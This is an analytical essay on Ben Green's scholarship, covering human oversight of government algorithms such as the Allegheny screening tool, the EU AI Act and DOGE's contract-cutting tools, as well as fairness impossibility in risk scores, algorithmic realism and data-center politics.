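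The result is different for pretrial release. Some critics would ban risk scores here. Even without a ban, the decision requires so much discretion that the judge should decide alone unless research shows that a score improves decisions and that judges can oversee it. Green and Chen's experiments and the Dane County trial did not show this, so on that evidence a court could not use the tool.

Green does not estimate the expense or delay his proposal would cause. A small county may be unable to pay for two rounds of experiments, and the delay could keep out a useful tool as well as a harmful one. The proposal also holds algorithms to a test that unaided officials do not have to pass, even if their decisions are biased or inaccurate. Green replies that governments that reject an algorithm can pursue other reforms instead of keeping the status quo. Public approval is an uncertain safeguard as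 well, because most voters will never face a bail hearing or a child-welfare investigation and may approve a tool that burdens the few who do.

### When the staff were right

The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from Allegheny County. Its tool, introduced in August 2016, scores reports of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 based on the chance that a child will be removed from home or reported again. When the predicted risk of removal is 18 or higher, a hotline worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

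After the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for some of the model's inputs, so workers had seen incorrect scores. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this error to test whether workers followed bad scores. Decisions moved closer to the tool's recommendations overall after its introduction, but workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. In particular, they caught cases where the score understated the risk. Racial and socioeconomic disparities were substantially smaller than if the county had followed the algorithm alone, though no smaller than before the tool was introduced.

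Green mentions an earlier version of this study in a single clause, as an exception. It deserves more weight than that, because it concerns trained staff making real decisions. It also suggests that oversight can work when people have information the model lacks. The hotline workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, whereas the participants in Green and Chen's experiments saw little that the model had not already used. However, the errors were often mild. Fogliato and colleagues also counted a score as wrong when it differed from what the model should have produced, so staff who notice a missing record may still overlook a bias in the model itself.

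Better training and design might extend this success to other agencies. Green accepts that some improvement is likely and recommends more research on methods such as asking people for their own judgment before showing them the algorithm's. But he gives three reasons to doubt that such measures can fix the problems with human oversight.

One objection is that overseeing an algorithm is harder than the job it replaces. Agencies adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes. In a University of Michigan news item (Hindi 2025, in *Green*), Green asks why people who are bad at making predictions would be good at evaluating them. One answer, from the Allegheny study, is that a person who predicts less accurately overall may still have information about a case that the model lacks.

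Green also argues that human oversight has no clear measure of success. Governments want algorithms for their consistency and human reviewers for their flexibility, and every override gives up some consistency for flexibility. Until someone decides how much of each is desirable, nobody can say whether reviewers override too often or too rarely. The balance is difficult to strike. In Allegheny, workers showed a slight automation bias in the high-scoring cases where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the tool.

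Green's remaining reason would hold even if human reviewers corrected every mistake. They could not remedy an algorithm whose purpose is unjust, and their review would make it harder to oppose. An accurate facial recognition system, for example, would still expand police surveillance. This is a sound argument against judging algorithms by accuracy alone, but it applies to any safeguard that works, including Green's own. A council's vote would probably give a harmful tool more legitimacy than a clerk's review does. His proposal therefore depends heavily on correctly choosing which uses to ban outright.

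### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act was among Green's 41 documents. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 keeps human oversight as one of its main safeguards for "high-risk" systems, including many used in policing, welfare and the courts. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it.

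Article 14 is more specific than the older restrictions on "solely" automated decisions, but Green's main criticism still applies. Knowing about automation bias does not remove it, and the article does not require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors. Its strictest rule, which would have been relevant in Detroit, covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this rule for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

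The Act also prohibits some uses of AI, including predicting "solely" from profiling or personality traits whether a person will commit a crime. It permits systems that support a human assessment already based on facts about a crime, so human involvement again helps determine whether a use is lawful.

The oversight duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for uses such as policing and welfare, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

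### DOGE and AI in federal agencies

In 2025 the United States moved toward much faster adoption of AI in government. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting initiative led at first by Elon Musk, planned an "AI-first strategy" for the federal government. It wanted to use AI to find fraud and redundant contracts and to automate much of federal employees' work.

In *DOGE Plan to Push AI Across the US Federal Government* (March 2025), Green predicted that the plan would produce many baseless findings of waste and fraud. He expected engineers to misunderstand government databases and AI tools to mistake complementary contracts for duplicates. He warned that people who lost money might get no notice, no appeal and no explanation beyond the AI's output. He cited MiDAS as a precedent, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency had adopted to detect fraud and replace a third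 of its staff. It increased suspected fraud cases fivefold, and 93% of the accusations were wrong.

In June, Green (2025) argued more generally, in *Using AI to Reform Government is Much Harder Than it Looks*, that good test scores do not show that a tool can do a real job, that tools often fail to fit the way staff work, and that people are bad at judging AI advice. He concluded that governments should require evidence that a tool is reliable, that workers find it useful and that it improves their decisions. Some of his technical claims have dated. He wrote that AI could not handle the security, integration and maintenance that government software requires, but coding agents have since become far more capable. His point about fitting tools to work holds up better, although one of his examples is debatable. He wrote that Allegheny caseworkers often ignored their tool because it predicted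 risk over two years while they worried about immediate safety, but Fogliato and colleagues had found that the tool did shift decisions.

A case at the Department of Veterans Affairs matched his predictions most closely. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer with no government experience had written a tool on his second day to identify contracts the department could cancel. The tool assessed each contract from about its first 2,500 words. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000, and it marked over 2,000 as "munchable". ProPublica found that the department had canceled at least two dozen of these, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research.

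The engineer said that no contract ended "without human review", and the department said its experts reviewed each decision several times. Green had warned about this defense, telling Hendrix (2025), in *Following DOGE, US States Pursue 'Efficiency' Initiatives*, that the phrase "human in the loop" provides cover for agencies. It is harder to establish whether the review failed, because the department disclosed little about how it made its decisions. The engineer said staff had corrected some of the tool's errors. But before he arrived, employees sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters.

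In another set of cuts, DOGE staff used ChatGPT and keywords related to diversity programs to choose which National Endowment for the Humanities grants to cancel. In May 2026 a federal judge declared the cancellations unlawful and found that the staff had no authority to make them, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). The government had argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing, whereas officials in Detroit had blamed the employees. The judge rejected the government's argument and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", according to the Free Speech Center at MTSU's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*. The ruling put responsibility on the government, as Green's approach would, but it came more than a year after the grants ended.

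DOGE's savings were also smaller than it claimed, as Green had said in March 2025. Burgat's *DOGE Got Audited, and the Receipts Were a Mess* (2026) reports that by 2026 DOGE's website listed about $110 billion in savings from canceled contracts, grants and leases, and that DOGE shut down that summer. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in *DOGE WALL OF RECEIPTS* (2026) that the site overstated savings from leases alone by more than $80 million. This supports Green's complaint about DOGE's accounting but is not evidence about the quality of its AI tools.

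Green did not foresee that DOGE might slow the spread of useful AI. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argues that DOGE did this by driving out technical staff and presenting AI as a way to cut jobs, which gave the remaining employees a reason to resist even tools that could help them.

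## From fair algorithms to Algorithmic Realism and the data center debate

Green wrote his work on human oversight mainly for the governments that buy algorithms. Since 2018 he has also written for the people who build them, starting with the argument that these developers cannot be politically neutral.

In *Data Science as Political Action* (2018), Green uses "politics" to mean the social processes that shape people's rights, status and resources, not just parties and elections. In this sense, a data scientist whose model helps decide who gets a job offer or where police patrol is already a political actor. In the essay, which he later revised, Green responds to three arguments he often hears from data scientists.

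Green points to the traffic engineers of the 1920s in response to people who say "I'm just an engineer", meaning that other people decide how to use a tool. Cities hired these engineers as disinterested experts when cars brought chaos to the streets. They retimed traffic signals so that cars could flow freely, which helped turn streets into places for cars, although no law required this.

Others accept that their tools affect people but say it isn't their job to take political stances. Green replies that they take one when they accept someone else's definition of the problem. Wage theft, in which employers withhold pay they owe, costs more than all other kinds of theft combined. Police rarely pursue it, so predictive policing doesn't cover it. Someone who builds a crime prediction program from ordinary police data therefore accepts a view about which crimes matter.

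Green thinks the most sophisticated reply is that an imperfect tool can still do some good. He objects that data scientists rarely say what they mean by "good". Under the label of "social good", some teams have tried to make police more accountable, while a team at the University of Southern California used notoriously biased Los Angeles police data to build a model that classifies gang crimes.

Green argues that data science is already political, in response to the objection that his approach politicizes a technical field. In his view, work that leaves existing arrangements alone looks neutral only because it doesn't challenge them, and resisting a reform is as political as proposing one. He adds that data scientists need not share one political vision, and that unelected experts should not gain more power over public decisions.

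This is a good answer to people who think their work has no politics, but a weaker argument for the "politics of social justice" that Green wants the field to adopt. A data scientist who openly favors more policing has also recognized herself as a political actor, and the case against neutrality doesn't show that she is wrong. The impossibility of perfect neutrality also doesn't make all work equally partisan. A statistics office that publishes its methods can still be useful to people who disagree about politics.

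### Why a risk score cannot be fair in every sense

Many computer scientists hoped to handle the political question of fairness with mathematics. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green 2021; journal version 2022) recounts the difficulties they encountered. In 2016 ProPublica examined COMPAS risk scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have been labeled "high risk." Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the label was fair because Black and white defendants who received it were about equally likely to reoffend.

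Each side was using a reasonable definition of fairness. ProPublica's, which researchers call "separation", requires equal error rates across groups. Northpointe's, called "sufficiency", requires that a given score mean the same level of risk in every group. Kleinberg and colleagues in 2016 and Chouldechova in 2017 showed that a model generally cannot satisfy both. For a model that labels people either high risk or not, the conflict follows from an identity:

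FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- **p** is the base rate, the share of a group who go on to be arrested again.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labeled high risk who are arrested again.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of people arrested again whom the model had not labeled high risk.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of people not arrested again whom the model had labeled high risk.

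If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but p differs, FPR must differ too. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Arrested again | 500 | 300 |
| Arrested again and labeled high risk | 350 | 210 |
| Not arrested again but labeled high risk | 150 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500, or 30% | 90 of 700, or about 13% |

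The label is right 70% of the time in both groups, but people who would have stayed out of trouble are more than twice as likely to receive it in group A as in group B. The model could equalize these error rates by wrongly labeling 210 people in group B instead of 90, but the label would then be right only half the time in that group. The conflict disappears only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

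### From formal to substantive fairness

Most researchers responded by choosing one definition or looking for a compromise. In *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, Green (2020) instead asks why the base rates differ and what the court does to people with high scores.

Green separates two problems that people often call "bias". Police may arrest Black people more often for the same behavior, which makes the data wrong. But discrimination in housing, schooling and policing can also raise the actual rate of crime in a community, and then accurate data will reflect that injustice. Green imagines a model that predicts reoffending perfectly. In the example above, it would predict that half of group A and 30% of group B will reoffend, with no false positives in either. It would satisfy both definitions of fairness, but a court that jailed everyone predicted to reoffend would still jail a far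 larger share of group A. In Green's view, this would punish Black communities for conditions that discrimination had created.

In 2020 Green drew a further conclusion, which he called the "incompatibility of equality". Formal equality means treating similar people alike, while substantive equality looks at how groups actually fare. Green argued that the impossibility result proves that formal equality must produce substantive inequality in an unequal society. This argument measures substantive equality by equal error rates, but his own perfect model shows that this measure fails, because the model equalizes error rates and leaves the inequality in place. In the later paper he treats both definitions of fairness as formal. That version of the argument is stronger because it no longer depends on the impossibility result, only on the premises that past injustice has made some groups riskier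 on average and that the government punishes people for being risky.

The later paper sets out a three-step method, which Green calls substantive algorithmic fairness:

1. **Diagnose the inequality.** Ask whether differences between groups reflect a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, the usual mathematical tests are enough.
2. **Look for reforms on either side of the decision.** A "relational" reform reduces the differences that people bring to it, and a "structural" reform reduces the harm to those who receive an unfavorable decision.
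3. **Ask whether an algorithm would help with those reforms.** Often it will not.

For pretrial release, the relational reforms include better access to education, welfare and housing, which Green cites as ways to reduce crime. In the formula, they would narrow the gap in p. The structural reforms would make a high score less damaging. Courts could stop detaining people charged with misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies, which several places have done without an increase in reoffending, and could offer high-risk defendants support instead of jail. Algorithms might help by directing that support or speeding up the removal of old criminal records.

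Defenders of formal criteria can reply that a judge has to decide about the defendant in court today, and better schools will not settle that case. Even a county that detains very few people needs some rule for choosing them, and only a formal test can show whether a score means the same thing for everyone. Unequal thresholds would also treat two people with the same risk differently because of race, which American law often forbids. Green himself quotes Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that algorithms "force us to make more explicit judgments about underlying principles".

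Green replies that this argument treats the choice between release and detention as fixed, when governments can change it. He also has evidence that explicit rules can change. In 2017 the federal immigration agency ICE changed its risk tool to recommend detention in every case. With some tools, as few as 3.8% of the people in the highest risk category are rearrested. These examples show that a formal test cannot protect defendants from a harsh policy, but they don't remove the need for such a test. Green partly accepts this, since he says his method expands formal fairness rather than completely rejecting it.

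The disagreement is also about goals. In the 2020 paper, Green judges reforms by a standard he takes from the prison abolition movement, which works toward a society without prisons. Someone who wants to shrink the prison system but not abolish it could accept his diagnosis and still favor a risk score that reliably kept more people out of jail.

### What company ethics principles do

Technology companies responded to criticism of their products by publishing ethical principles. A 2019 analysis counted 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies. In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), Green accepts that efforts to improve engineers' design decisions can do some good. But he argues that the principles mostly protect companies' reputations and help them resist regulation, which critics call "ethics-washing".

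He gives three reasons why the principles rarely change what companies do. The principles are too abstract to settle conflicts, and the boards that oversee them usually cannot veto a project. The principles also focus on the choices of individual engineers, who have little power over strategy. Finally, companies set the principles aside when they threaten revenue. Microsoft promised not to deploy facial recognition where it would endanger democratic freedoms, then invested in AnyVision, an Israeli company whose technology supported military surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank. Google fired Timnit Gebru and Meg Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team, after it objected to their paper on the harms of large language models.

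Green finds a precedent in the 1970s, when biologists met at Asilomar, California, to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. By his account, they kept the most controversial uses off the agenda and presented the rest as a technical problem that only biologists could manage, which helped them avoid outside regulation. He calls it an "ironic parallel" that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, held a conference at Asilomar in 2017 and produced 23 principles for AI.

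The cases support his claim that principles without enforcement are weak, but are less conclusive about whether principles are useless. Microsoft's investment was embarrassing partly because critics could hold the company to its public promise. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone footage, after employees objected on ethical grounds, although it later pursued new military contracts. Green credits most real improvements to collective pressure from workers, activists and journalists, which fits both cases.

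### Algorithmic realism

Green's alternative for data science began in *Algorithmic Realism* (2020), a paper he wrote with the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen. They call the field's usual way of thinking "algorithmic formalism". A formalist states a problem as inputs, outputs and a goal, then judges the solution by its mathematical properties. This makes hard problems manageable, but it ignores anything outside the model, such as how a police department will use a prediction.

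Green and Viljoen compare this with American law. From about 1860 into the early twentieth century, legal formalists tried to organize the law around scientific principles and deduce decisions from them. Their reasoning upheld very unequal conditions because it did not consider how the principles affected people. The legal realists criticized the formalists and made those effects part of legal argument. The realists still used formal reasoning, and Green and Viljoen want computer scientists to keep using it too.

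MIT Press published Green's book-length version, *Algorithmic Realism: Data Science Practices to Promote Social Justice*, on October 6, 2026. In the interview *Ben Green on Algorithmic Realism*, Green (2026) explains that other data scientists often accepted his criticisms but asked, "How do I do that?" He wrote the book to answer that question. In *Pour un réalisme algorithmique*, a long and sympathetic French reading, Guillaud (2026) describes the book as a manual for people who work with data.

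The manual's main tool is a longer version of the data science workflow. Green, in *Algorithmic Realism*, a set of slides for a talk that preceded the book, lists twelve steps:

| Stage | Steps |
|---|---|
| Problem scoping | Identify a problematic situation; diagnose the problem; develop reform strategies |
| Problem formulation | Specify concrete goals; identify roles for data science; formulate a prediction problem |
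| Model development | Curate data; train a model; make predictions and evaluate the model |
| Implementation | Anticipate impacts and mitigate harms; implement the algorithm; measure impacts and mitigate harms |

Ordinary training concentrates on model development. Under Green's workflow, a team doesn't define what to predict until the sixth step, and it may find before then that it doesn't need a prediction. In the book, the workflow also covers retiring an algorithm that is no longer useful.

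Green's early work in Memphis shows what the extra steps are for. His team built a website that predicted which properties needed investment. In *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* (Hendrix, 2026), Green says the site stopped working soon after the handover because the city lacked the staff to maintain it. The city also lacked the money to repair or demolish the houses the model identified. If the team had first asked what Memphis could maintain and act on, it might have built something simpler or decided not to build anything.

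The Boston ambulance project, which led to the Squad 80 unit, went better. According to Guillaud's account of the book, the ambulance service wanted faster responses, and the obvious technical project was to position its vehicles better. Green found that much of the demand came from people who needed social services, and that these calls clustered in certain neighborhoods in the late afternoon and early evening. He and the service proposed a dedicated team, a useful staffing change that required no sophisticated algorithm.

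In his criticism of tech ethics, Green faulted company principles for relying on individual engineers who cannot change their employers' strategy. The book, a manual for data scientists, has the same limit. An analyst can diagnose a problem carefully and still have a manager who wants the prediction. Green and Viljoen had conceded that algorithmic realism may do little about exploitative business models or discriminatory policies. In the slides, Green also proposes changes beyond the individual, including clinical courses in which students work on real problems, stricter peer review of claims about social impact, and more public-interest jobs. These would help most in universities and governments, and least in companies that profit from the tools he criticizes.

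Working with experts from other fields is also difficult. In *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Green and several colleagues studied the translation of law into software. According to the Berkman Klein Center, they found that computer scientists and legal experts approach the task differently.

### Data centers

Since 2025 Green has also worked on the effects of data centers, which house the servers that run AI. In July 2025 he and Terry Nguyen, a recent Michigan public policy graduate, published a brief, *What Happens When Data Centers Come to Town?* They argued that data centers use so much energy and water that targeted policies are needed to limit environmental damage and protect nearby communities.

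Pennsylvania's Department of Environmental Protection asked Green to address its Citizens Advisory Council in November 2025, according to the Ford School. In February 2026, he testified on data centers before a Michigan House oversight subcommittee. He urged politicians in Tech Policy Press that March to take notice of growing public anger about data centers, and argued in the Harvard Gazette in April that the public is right to be concerned.

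Supporters usually point to construction jobs, local tax revenue and the computing power that AI services need. Green told Gizmodo in October 2025 that he did not find the case for the projects "super compelling". The strength of that case depends on the terms of each deal. A tax break weakens the revenue argument, and construction jobs end when the building is finished. But a town that collects most of the normal taxes, and makes the company pay for its own power lines and water supply, may get a good bargain.

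Green has also defended the opponents' movement as genuine, telling Fortune in June 2026 that anyone who doubts it should attend the community meetings. In October, he told a Chicago television station that data centers had become a major issue in the midterm elections and that communities were organizing to block them.

Crowded meetings are good evidence that the anger is real, but they cannot show whether a project would do more harm than good. People near the site bear the noise, water use and strain on the power grid, while many who benefit from the computing live elsewhere and will never attend the meetings. Green's preference for public approval therefore has a different weakness here than with bail algorithms, because a town may reject a data center whose benefits go mostly to outsiders.
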